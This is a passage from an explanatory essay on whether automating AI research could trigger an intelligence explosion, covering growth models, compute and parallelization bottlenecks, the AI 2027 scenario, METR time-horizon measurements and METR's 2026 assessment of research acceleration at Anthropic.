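| 32-fold | 14.1 months | 1.5 months | 4.9 months |
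| 512-fold | 17.3 months | 16 days | 7 weeks |
| about 33,000-fold | 18.7 months | 3 days | 10 days |
| about a million-fold | 18.9 months | 19 hours | 2.6 days |

For the first year, the researchers would see rapid but fairly ordinary progress. Software would improve about 370-fold in the 17 months it takes to reach tenfold speed, and then without limit in the next two months. The sudden change therefore comes in the last few weeks, where the model, like Solomonoff's equations, is least believable. The model supports the claim that progress might become several times faster within a year and a half much better than the claim that everything would change in a week.

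The 19 months begin when AI has taken over all AI research, so they say nothing about when that will happen.

The timetable also depends on the difference between λ and β, not only on their ratio, r, because the difference affects how long each doubling takes. Ho and Whitfill hope that the ratio is more reliable than either exponent by itself, but they consider a λ above 1 unrealistic, because it implies that twice as many researchers would make more than twice as much progress, with no duplicated work. If λ is instead 1 and r stays at 1.39, β falls to 0.72 and the difference shrinks from 0.39 to 0.28. Progress then takes 23 months to reach tenfold speed instead of 17, and the singular date moves from 19 months to 26.

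### How well is r known?

Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, but their 90 per cent intervals, which should contain the true value with 90 per cent probability, are far wider. The interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields, computer vision and reinforcement learning, extend below 1, to 0.73 and 0.38 respectively.

The next table shows how much this matters. It keeps the first doubling at 4.5 months, sets β at 1 and changes only r.

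| r | Where the value comes from | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Singular date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.21 | Top of the interval for language models | 22 per cent | 5.7 months | 5.7 months |
| 1.39 | Chan and colleagues' example | 76 per cent | 18 months | 19 months |
| 1.07 | Bottom of the interval for language models | 95 per cent | 3 years | 8 years |
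| 1 | Dividing line | the same | 3.75 years | none |
| 0.73 | Bottom of another field's interval | 121 per cent | 10 years | none |
| 0.38 | Bottom of the remaining field's interval | 154 per cent | 51 years | none |

Even the language-model interval, which lies wholly above 1, allows anything from an explosion within six months to one that takes eight years.

Much of the uncertainty comes from the method. Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research input has grown. If input doubled once while software quality doubled twice, r is 2. Nobody has a direct record of research input, so Ho and Whitfill counted published papers. For language models, they used papers on deep learning and natural language processing, which leaves out contributions from other fields. For example, language models such as the Transformer commonly use "residual connections",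 an idea that owes a great deal to computer vision research. Adding every computer vision paper would not solve the problem, because most have nothing to do with language.

Their data on research output is also weak. They had only an average rate of improvement, not a year-by-year series, so they had to assume the rate was constant. The arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, may have sped up improvement.

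A more worrying problem, according to Chan and colleagues, is that some of the progress credited to better ideas may have come from more chips, because computing power grew very quickly during the years that the estimates cover. Some ideas also bring large gains only when developers have a lot of computing power. The Transformer, the design behind most language models, brings fairly small gains without it. During an explosion driven by software alone, the stock of chips would hardly grow, so r would be lower than the historical record suggests.

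Other errors could work in the opposite direction. Most estimates cover only the main training stage and leave out later improvements, such as better ways for a finished model to use tools. They also treat having more capable researchers as equivalent to having more researchers. If one brilliant researcher can do what no number of mediocre ones could, these estimates undervalue gains in capability.

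Ho and Whitfill don't think more statistical analysis of existing data will help much. They suggest experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measuring how many useful ideas each group finds. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum doubted this was the right approach and would rather directly study the obstacles to automating research, such as how much data AI systems need to learn a task.

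### When the chips run short

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and tests need chips. Ho and Whitfill tried to allow for this with figures from OpenAI for 2022 to 2025. Each year the company's spending on computing rose about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language-model software roughly tripled. They gave computing a weight of two thirds and staff one third, which is roughly how OpenAI seems to divide its research spending. In continuous growth rates, research input grew at

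⅔ × 1.3 + ⅓ × 0.85 = 1.15

while software improved at 1.1. Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives an r of about 0.96, just below the dividing line.

That figure applies when staff and chips increase together. With a fixed number of chips, doubling the researchers raises total research input by only 26 per cent (a factor of 2^(1/3)), so the returns that matter for an explosion are a third of r. This reduces the estimates of 1.2 and 1.9 to 0.4 and 0.63, and Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that the correction puts all their central estimates below 1. On this calculation, progress would slow down after full automation.

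The correction assumes a particular degree to which researchers and chips can substitute for each other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). The table shows the effect of adding researchers when the number of chips is fixed and both inputs start with equal weight.

| Researchers (start = 1) | Research input if σ = 0.5 | If σ = 1 | If σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
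| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 100 | 2,550 |

When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, like bicycles and riders, and research input can never rise above a ceiling. They are substitutes when σ is above 1, so clever researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, perhaps by designing or choosing experiments better.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) worked out the conditions for an explosion in each case. If σ is above 1, λ must be larger than β, as before. If σ is below 1, ideas must become easier to find as software improves. They consider this implausible because a fixed number of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion.

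They estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. If a company responds by using far more computing per employee, computing and labor are probably substitutes. This test gave a σ of 2.58, which would make an intelligence explosion possible.

Then they changed one assumption, counting an experiment as useful only if it is nearly as large as the training run for the newest model. When models become ten times as large, the same chips can run only a tenth as many useful experiments, so each experiment has become more expensive even though computing has become cheaper. With this change, σ came out at −0.10. σ cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra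 experiments.

Neither result is secure. Whitfill and Wu had one report of how OpenAI divided its computing between research and training in 2024, and they applied the same ratio of one to three to every company in every year. This especially weakens the second estimate, because it amounts to assuming that the number of possible experiments never changed. Their staff counts include people who do no research, and they had to estimate many of the wages from job advertisements and similar sources. They say the first estimate uses better data. But allowing for the size of the newest models completely changed its answer, which should not have happened if its assumptions were right.

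Much therefore depends on whether small experiments can predict what will work in large models. If researchers can learn what they need from runs a thousandth of the full size, they can do a thousand times as many. That fixed advantage doesn't remove the ceiling, but AI researchers who kept getting better at extrapolating from small runs might keep raising it. Chan and colleagues note that developers already extrapolate some results from very small runs.

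Even if computing power limits software progress, the ceiling can be high enough to allow a great deal of acceleration first. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a post by Davidson, examines a standard economic formula in which chips and researchers are mild complements, with σ equal to about 0.83. If both inputs have equal weight, the formula implies that an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress about 30 times (2^5, or 32). If computing has a weight of two thirds, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation, the ceiling is 1.5^5, or about 7.6. Either speedup would be dramatic but temporary, because progress would slow as the remaining ideas got harder and the extra researchers could no longer compensate.

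Besides a shortage of chips for experiments, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) discusses possible shortages of human labour, of computing power to run the AI researchers, and of computing power to train new models.

### Twenty million researchers

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens (words or parts of words) a day. In one set of tests, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on a research task lasting up to a working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers (plausibly 2 million to 200 million), compared with the thousands that the leading companies employ.

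The basic equation doesn't give a sensible result for a thousandfold jump in the number of researchers. With λ at 1.40, the pace of progress would be multiplied by 1,000^1.40, or about 16,000, so the first doubling of software quality would take 12 minutes instead of 4.5 months. Chan and colleagues' example avoids this result by starting at the present pace. They also warn that researchers have tested such equations only against growth of a few per cent a year.

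How fast AI could improve itself depends partly on how much of the work can be done at the same time. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) imagines trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers could do this in ten minutes. They would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over, and some of these steps can begin only when others have finished.

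He sees two such limits in AI research. Some calculations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, so extra chips allow more runs side by side but do not make any single run much shorter. Researchers also have to avoid repeating one another's work, learn from one another's results and combine what they find. They could not avoid these limits by trying every possible model at once, because a model with ten trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, has at least 2^(10 trillion) possible versions, and light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross the building that stored them.

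Trammell therefore adds another factor to the model, which he calls parallelization technology. It includes anything that lets more researchers work usefully at the same time, such as Anthropic's system for coordinating teams of AI agents. At any moment, progress depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the means of coordinating them. There are three possibilities:

- If coordination improves at least as fast as the number of researchers grows, the usual model still holds.
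- If it improves more slowly than that, but faster than the technology the researchers are working on, an explosion still happens but takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

This weakens the evidence for an explosion more than the evidence against one. An r below 1 would still rule out an explosion in Trammell's model, but an r above 1 would no longer be enough to predict one, because historical data can't show how well a thousand times as many researchers could work together. Trammell thinks a lack of researchers has usually mattered more so far, so the other limit may hardly appear in that data.

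He does not conclude that an explosion is unlikely. Automated researchers should be much easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with identical knowledge and share all their notes. They could also become better at choosing what to work on, and they wouldn't leave to found a rival company. But at present, copies of one system tend to have the same blind spots. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time to see when adding more stops helping.

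More copies also can't help with work that AI is unable to do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this limit by separating two effects of better technology. The same chips supply more AI research, and AI takes over some tasks that only people could do before. The model leaves out shortages of chips for training and experiments, so it shows what is needed for AI to replace human researchers, but not whether replacing them would be enough. In Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the speed-up similarly depends on the share of tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

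### Forethought's odds

Despite these doubts, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), concluded from the historical estimates that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI had automated AI research. Davidson and Houlden then simulated how far and how fast such an explosion might go. They put the chance of more than three years of AI progress in less than one year at about 60 per cent, and the chance of more than ten years' progress in that time at about 20 per cent.

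Forethought's simulations start when AI can do all AI research, and hold the number of chips constant. They also assume that half of recent progress came from better software and half from more computing power. To match three years of ordinary progress, software alone must therefore make six years' worth of progress. At Chan and colleagues' starting rate of one doubling every 4.5 months, that is 16 doublings, or about a 65,000-fold improvement. Matching ten years of ordinary progress would take 53 doublings, or about a 10¹⁶-fold improvement.

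The calculation suggests that the larger explosion is so much less likely because software would need far more room to improve. In Chan and colleagues' example, every doubling after the second fits into the last 11 months before the singular date, so there is enough time for either 16 doublings or 53. But 53 doublings would require software to improve by a factor of ten thousand trillion. Any real system must reach limits at some point, when r falls below 1, and nobody knows how far away those limits are.

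The percentages are the researchers' own judgements about uncertain inputs, and there are no past intelligence explosions to check them against. They are most useful for showing what people who take the idea seriously expect. Even those people think ten years of progress in one year is unlikely.

### A floor under the generation time

The continuous equations behind these calculations also assume that each small improvement immediately speeds up the search for the next. Real AI systems improve in rounds. A team trains a model, the model helps with research, and the results go into the next model. Ord asked what happens to an explosion when the mathematics includes the length of a round, called the generation time.

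Suppose that round number n takes a time Tₙ and adds an amount ΔAₙ to the system's ability. Ord proved that growth becomes infinite at a finite date only if both of these conditions hold:

- The times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total. He calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's puzzles about fitting infinitely many steps into a finite time.
- The gains ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … add up to infinity, which he calls the boundlessness condition.

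Each round adds a finite amount of ability, so ability can become infinite by a given date only if infinitely many rounds finish by then, which requires the Zeno condition. The gains must also add up to an infinite total, or ability will stay finite even after infinitely many rounds. If both conditions hold, infinitely many rounds finish in a finite time, and ability grows past every limit.

Neither condition can make up for the other. If the rounds take 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, their total length is infinite, and growth is never singular, even if every round multiplies ability by a rapidly increasing factor. If round n takes 1/n^1.01 years instead, the total is finite, and growth is singular even if the gains shrink as 1, ½, ⅓ and so on. Whether growth is singular therefore depends mostly on how quickly the rounds get shorter, and surprisingly little on the amount gained in each round.

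Generation time (how long one round of improvement takes) is easy to confuse with doubling time (how long the software takes to become twice as good). A round that takes three months and makes the software eight times better has a doubling time of one month. If the next round also takes three months but makes the software 64 times better, the doubling time falls to two weeks while the generation time stays the same. Doubling times can therefore shrink towards zero without growth becoming infinite at any particular date.

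This makes a large difference to the 19-month example. Chan and colleagues report that training runs for the most advanced models can take three months or more. Suppose that improvements reach the AI researchers only when a new model is ready, every three months. At the starting rate of 13.5 per cent a month, three months of research improve the software by 40.5 per cent, so the equation becomes:

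next A = A + 0.405 × A^1.39

The table compares the original example with two versions that have this floor. One version lets a single round improve the software by any amount, and the other limits the improvement to a doubling.

| Improvement in software | No floor | Three-month rounds, no limit on gains | Three-month rounds, at most one doubling each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-fold | 14 months | 21 months | 21 months |
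| 512-fold | 17 months | 30 months | 33 months |
| about a million-fold | 18.9 months | 39 months | 5.5 years |
| about a billion-fold | 19 months | 42 months | 8 years |
| infinite | 19 months | never | never |

After 18 months, when the original model is about to explode, software in both of the other versions has improved only about 18-fold. Growth still becomes extremely fast in the version without a limit on gains, but only because the software becomes about 280 times better in the single round that ends at month 42, which is hard to believe. When each round can at most double the software, growth settles into an ordinary exponential of 16-fold a year.

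The minimum training time might be less than three months. Developers can improve a model after its main training without starting again, and better software can shorten the training itself. Eth and Davidson considered AI systems that make each training run a little faster than the last. If this could continue indefinitely, and the runs shortened quickly enough, growth would be singular, but Ord expects training times to reach a minimum eventually. A minimum of one week would make little difference to the example until software had improved about 2,000-fold, after 18 months. It would then remove the final week or two, when nearly all of the most startling gains would otherwise occur.

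Some loops are far shorter than a week. An AI agent can take only seconds to rewrite the program that gives it tools and instructions. Ord doubts that this kind of loop could cause runaway improvement by itself, because the model inside the program stays the same and the useful changes soon run out. At the other extreme, developing a new way of making chips may take decades.

He therefore thinks that an explosion could plausibly go through these phases:

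0. People do the research, and ability grows exponentially at a human pace.
1. AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter. Growth is faster than exponential.
2. The rounds reach their minimum length. Growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.
3. Ability approaches a limit and levels off.

Someone who measured progress only during phase 1 might conclude that it was heading for infinity, when it was moving from a slow exponential to a fast one. If ability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, growth would be faster than exponential, but even if that pattern continued, ability would not reach infinity by any finite date. Whether growth is singular depends on its entire course, so no measurement over a limited period can settle it. An r above 1 is some evidence for an explosion, but Ord would also want to know how r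 is changing and how far the generation time can fall.

The limit in phase 3 might come well before the best possible intelligence. Software might reach the most that current designs or chips allow, or run out of data about subjects where learning requires slow physical experiments. A singularity in one measure also need not be a singularity in intelligence. For example, the average time between a system's mistakes could go to infinity, which would mean only that it had become perfectly reliable at the tasks being measured. Ho and Whitfill similarly argue that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that struggled to write a coherent page, would change very little.

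None of this rules out a rapid takeoff or makes one safe. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times as fast, even with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace.

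## 2025 and 2026: what has been measured as AI does AI research

Research at ten times its usual pace would be only a stage on the way in *AI 2027*, the most detailed scenario of a takeoff within months. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published it in April 2025. They describe a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses its best AI mainly for AI research:

| Date in the scenario | What OpenBrain's AI can do | Pace of algorithmic progress, compared with no help from AI |
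|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Helps programmers with well-defined tasks | 1.5 times |
| January 2027 | Almost matches the top human experts at research engineering | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Beats the best human programmers; 200,000 copies run at once | 4 times |
| September 2027 | Beats any human at AI research; 300,000 copies think about 50 times as fast as people | about 50 times |

The last column covers only progress from better algorithms, because the company's supply of chips grows separately. A factor of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes three months' worth of algorithmic progress in two months. Superintelligence arrives around the end of 2027, about nine months after the superhuman programmers.

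Even in this scenario, 200,000 superhuman programmers make algorithmic progress only four times as fast, because people still have to choose which experiments to run and wait for the results. The largest speedup comes when AI also chooses the experiments. The scenario's authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for these developments, but most of them expected they would probably take longer.

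Their *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compared the scenario with what had happened in 2025 and estimated that progress on measurable quantities had gone at very roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace. In the scenario, superhuman programmers arrive 23 months after its publication. At 65 per cent of that pace, they would arrive after 35 months, in March 2028. Kokotajlo's forecast is now close to that date. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), he moved his median date for AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because the length of task AI could complete was doubling about every four months, faster than he had assumed.

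### How long a task AI can finish

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, calls that length the time horizon. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, has an AI system attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the system's success rate to the time people needed. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. Task length refers to the time people need, so the system may finish an "eight-hour" task in twenty minutes.

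METR put the horizon of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours. The horizon grew about 200-fold in 35 months, or one doubling every four and a half months.

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR gave the next strong model, Claude Mythos Preview, a horizon of at least 16 hours and warned that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a system succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the system fails. If only five tasks took people longer than 16 hours, one lucky success would raise the success rate on those tasks by 20 percentage points, and the estimated horizon could jump by many hours. The test can therefore no longer show whether the trend is speeding up or slowing down.

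The horizon also depends heavily on the success rate required. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80 per cent horizon of only 27 minutes. The 80 per cent horizon may matter more for research. If a project needs ten steps in a row and the AI succeeds at each one 80 per cent of the time, it will complete the project only 11 per cent of the time unless somebody catches the mistakes.

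In a September 2026 guest post for the blog Noahpinion, the technology writer Ramez Naam analysed figures OpenAI had published from real research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human intervention 86 per cent of the time. Naam reports that their 80 per cent horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which they succeed 80 per cent of the time, was roughly 15 minutes over the first seven months of 2026, and that July was much like the average. He extrapolated from benchmark scores that GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's strongest model that summer, should have had a horizon of about four hours, 16 times as long. *AI 2027* implied about 11 hours by July, 44 times as long.

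Naam acknowledges that the two measures are not directly comparable. A researcher may step in to save time even when the model would eventually have succeeded, and people may give a better model harder work, which would hide its improvement. But a gap this large is a good reason not to treat METR's horizon as the length of research project a company can hand over to AI.

### How much of the research AI does

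Anthropic measures automation by sorting its research work by how much of it Claude, its family of AI models, is responsible for. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude did the work under human supervision. Naam notes that Claude led or collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work, and that Anthropic recorded no cases of Claude completing research entirely on its own. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so a change in how they rate it could also change the result.

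OpenAI describes its progress with a job title instead of a percentage. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security pointed out in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) that more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

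In an independent test described in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers, so the agents could not have learned the answers in training. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both resulting papers. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar result. Two papers are a very small sample, but the result fits the companies' own descriptions, in which AI is better at carrying out research than at judging what research is worth doing.

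That judgement may also be improving. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an Anthropic test in which people and Claude chose between possible next steps in a research project. Claude models released in 2025 made the better choice half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. Choosing the next step is easier than choosing a research question, but it is part of the same skill.

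### Why more automation may not bring faster progress

Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company's models did not improve eight times as fast. People still did part of the work, which limits the total speed-up, and some of the extra code was probably for projects that nobody would have bothered with before. A rise in AI's share of the work from 1 to 26 per cent could also mean that AI took over the easiest 25 per cent or so of the work.

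Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues describe another reason, which they call a growth spurt. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55, and making it a thousand times as efficient still leaves the total just over 50. Overall efficiency cannot more than double until AI can also improve the other process. AI is likely to help most where its suggestions take little computing power to check, such as making existing software run faster, and least where checking them means training a large new model.

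More agents may not help much either. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam looked at experiments similar to those Trammell wanted, in which many agents worked on the same problems. Extra agents solved a given set of problems faster, but on harder problems the gains shrank very quickly and sometimes seemed to stop. Naam says there are fewer experiments than he would like. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert similarly argues that repeated work and other friction grow as a company adds agents and computing power. He expects AI to become central to its own development without causing an intelligence explosion.

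Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, automation is more likely to speed up progress in a narrow range of abilities than in all of them. AI might become much better at programming, mathematics and improving algorithms, where results can be checked quickly, while still improving slowly at messier work. They add that a narrow system might still discover something widely useful, such as a way to learn from far fewer examples.

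### Has Anthropic's pace doubled?

The best way to tell whether automation speeds up progress is to measure the progress itself. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not doubled its pace. In September it still reported no sustained doubling.

The private version of the August report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that its central estimate of the speed-up was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR, which had access to the private report, calculated that one of its indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

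METR examined Anthropic's data between 12 August and 29 October. It interviewed staff and saw records of training and computing power, as well as benchmark results for unreleased models. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR judged that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range for the true figure as 1.3 to 3 times.

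The main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. It guessed that about 80 per cent of the acceleration was due to AI, but stressed how uncertain that share is.

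Much of the evidence comes from models that outsiders cannot test. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at public models could see one jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of 1.7 in its documentation for Haiku 5.5, and adding newer unreleased models raised the estimate to 1.9. Three of those models finished training between July and October.

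Several other things weaken the result:

- The index measures tasks with answers that are easy to verify, so it may overstate how much the models improved at other work.
- Progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration.
- Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so nobody outside can check the reasoning.

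ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes the reply of Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make them harder to check. He defended the redactions, saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other companies go faster too. That may be true, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

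The most dramatic figure, and the least reliable, comes from informal polls of Anthropic employees. On average, they estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated this as very weak evidence. Employees answered with little thought, and a twelvefold rise in one person's output does not necessarily make the whole company twelve times as fast. People also misjudge their own productivity. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20 per cent faster, but the tools had made them 19 per cent slower.

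Despite these doubts, METR's result is stronger evidence than the earlier estimates. METR measured progress in the models, not just the amount of automated work, and used private data that other outsiders had not seen. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold for an early warning. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote *Bio Anchors* and now works at METR, thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Earlier, in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from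 automated research was very low.

### Is this the pace of *AI 2027*?

Mowshowitz thinks METR's result puts Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario, even though the scenario has research going three times as fast by January 2027 and METR found a factor of only two. The two factors are not directly comparable, because the scenario's figures cover algorithms alone, while METR measured the improvement of whole models, part of which comes from growing computing power.

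Suppose that half of ordinary progress comes from better software, as Forethought assumes, and that the contribution from computing power has not sped up. For the total to double, software progress must triple:

½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2

If AI caused 80 per cent of the acceleration, its help alone would make software progress 2.6 times as fast. The scenario has a similar figure for January 2027, three months after METR's estimate. Using METR's full range of 1.3 to 3 in the same calculation gives results from about 1.5 times, the scenario's level for early 2026, to 4.2 times, its level for March 2027. Events could therefore be running months behind the scenario or months ahead of it.

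By early 2027 OpenBrain's AI nearly matches the best research engineers, whereas Anthropic's staff told METR that research was advancing mainly with AI assistance, not through fully autonomous contributions. However, METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

### Could the loop sustain itself?

A company can speed up without being in a self-sustaining loop. Anthropic went on adding chips during the period METR studied, even though the growth of its training compute had not accelerated. Cunningham and colleagues ask a stricter question, which is whether progress would keep accelerating if people, chips and every other outside input stopped growing. They trace one trip around the loop. Better software makes AI more capable, more capable AI adds to the total research effort, and more research effort improves the software. Acceleration sustains itself if

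r × q × 6.5 > 1

Here r is the returns to research effort, which the paper takes to be 1 because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The number 6.5 converts gains in software efficiency into points on the Epoch index, and implies that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. It comes from comparing models' scores with the computing power used to train them. The proportional increase in research effort from each extra point, q, is unknown.

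With r at 1, each doubling of software efficiency comes sooner than the last if q, the proportion each point adds to research effort, is more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent. At exactly that level, a doubling adds 4.5 points, which doubles the research effort, but the next doubling is also twice as hard, so it takes just as long.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI did little for engineers' productivity at the time of the earlier model, and for the later one they used a fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers had reported with Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. At that rate, a doubling of software efficiency raises research effort by only about 48 per cent but makes the next doubling twice as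 hard, so progress would slow without more people or chips.

The fourfold gain is probably too high, which strengthens the conclusion. But the threshold depends on growth rates that researchers don't know well. The first row of the table shows the paper's own case, and each of the other rows changes one growth rate.

| Software efficiency grows each year by a factor of | Research effort grows each year by a factor of | Gain per point needed |
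|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 15 per cent |
| 3.5 | 3 | 13 per cent |
| 10 | 3 | 7 per cent |
| 3 | 5 | 23 per cent |

The paper cites estimates of software progress as high as tenfold a year. At that rate, a 9 per cent gain would be enough for the loop to sustain itself. But the tenfold figure fits the rest of the calculation poorly. Training compute has been growing about 4.5-fold a year. Together with threefold software growth, that implies about 17 index points a year, fairly close to the 14 or 15 that Epoch AI has measured. Tenfold software growth would imply about 25.

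An average over 16 points can also hide a recent increase. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Anthropic's staff reported that their productivity doubled again between Mythos 5 and the newest internal model. If the two models were less than 4.5 points apart, and if the reports were accurate and applied to all research effort, the gain would be above 15 per cent a point. These assumptions are doubtful, given how weak METR considered the reports. Chan and colleagues nevertheless favour this more worrying reading of the trend and think newer systems are approaching the threshold.

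### How far short does it fall?

Naam thinks the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. By Cunningham and colleagues' central calculation, less than a doubling in strength would be enough. The difference depends largely on how much AI is helping now. In Cunningham and colleagues' formula, a five- to tenfold shortfall would mean that 16 points of improvement had raised total research effort by only about 28 to 64 per cent, rather than quadrupling it.

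That is not absurdly low, given that METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. In the same formula, those figures give a shortfall of about 3.6 to 7.3 times. Engineers are also only part of a company's research effort, and making them faster doesn't by itself increase the supply of chips. Naam assumes that returns diminish at every stage and would keep diminishing even if AI did all the research. He expects a runaway loop only if there is a major conceptual breakthrough.

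Another of his arguments has weakened since September. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* lists the lack of any sign that AI progress was accelerating as part of his case, and METR has since reported such a sign at Anthropic. The same article describes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who accept that progress has accelerated but find that each unit of it costs more than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

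The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI will soon improve at AI research as it did at mathematics, where it went from unreliable arithmetic to solving famous open problems in about three years. He thinks AI can practise thousands of times and check its results in both fields. He also calculates that one automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person. An AI that works ten times as fast as a person, for all 168 hours of the week instead of 40, does 42 times as much, so his figure is about right for the amount of work. But a mathematician can often check a proof on an ordinary computer, while checking a new way to train large models may require training one. The analogy is therefore strongest for research that small experiments can settle.

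Data may be another limit. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that in the fast scenarios, AI creates its own training material within months of automating research, and then finds a way to learn as efficiently as people do. Creating training material works well for mathematics and programming, where a computer can discard wrong answers, but it is harder in fields with no quick test of what is right. METR saw no evidence at Anthropic that algorithms, computing power or data would seriously hold back progress in the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this finding because its understanding of the obstacles changed several times during the assessment.

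### What researchers expected

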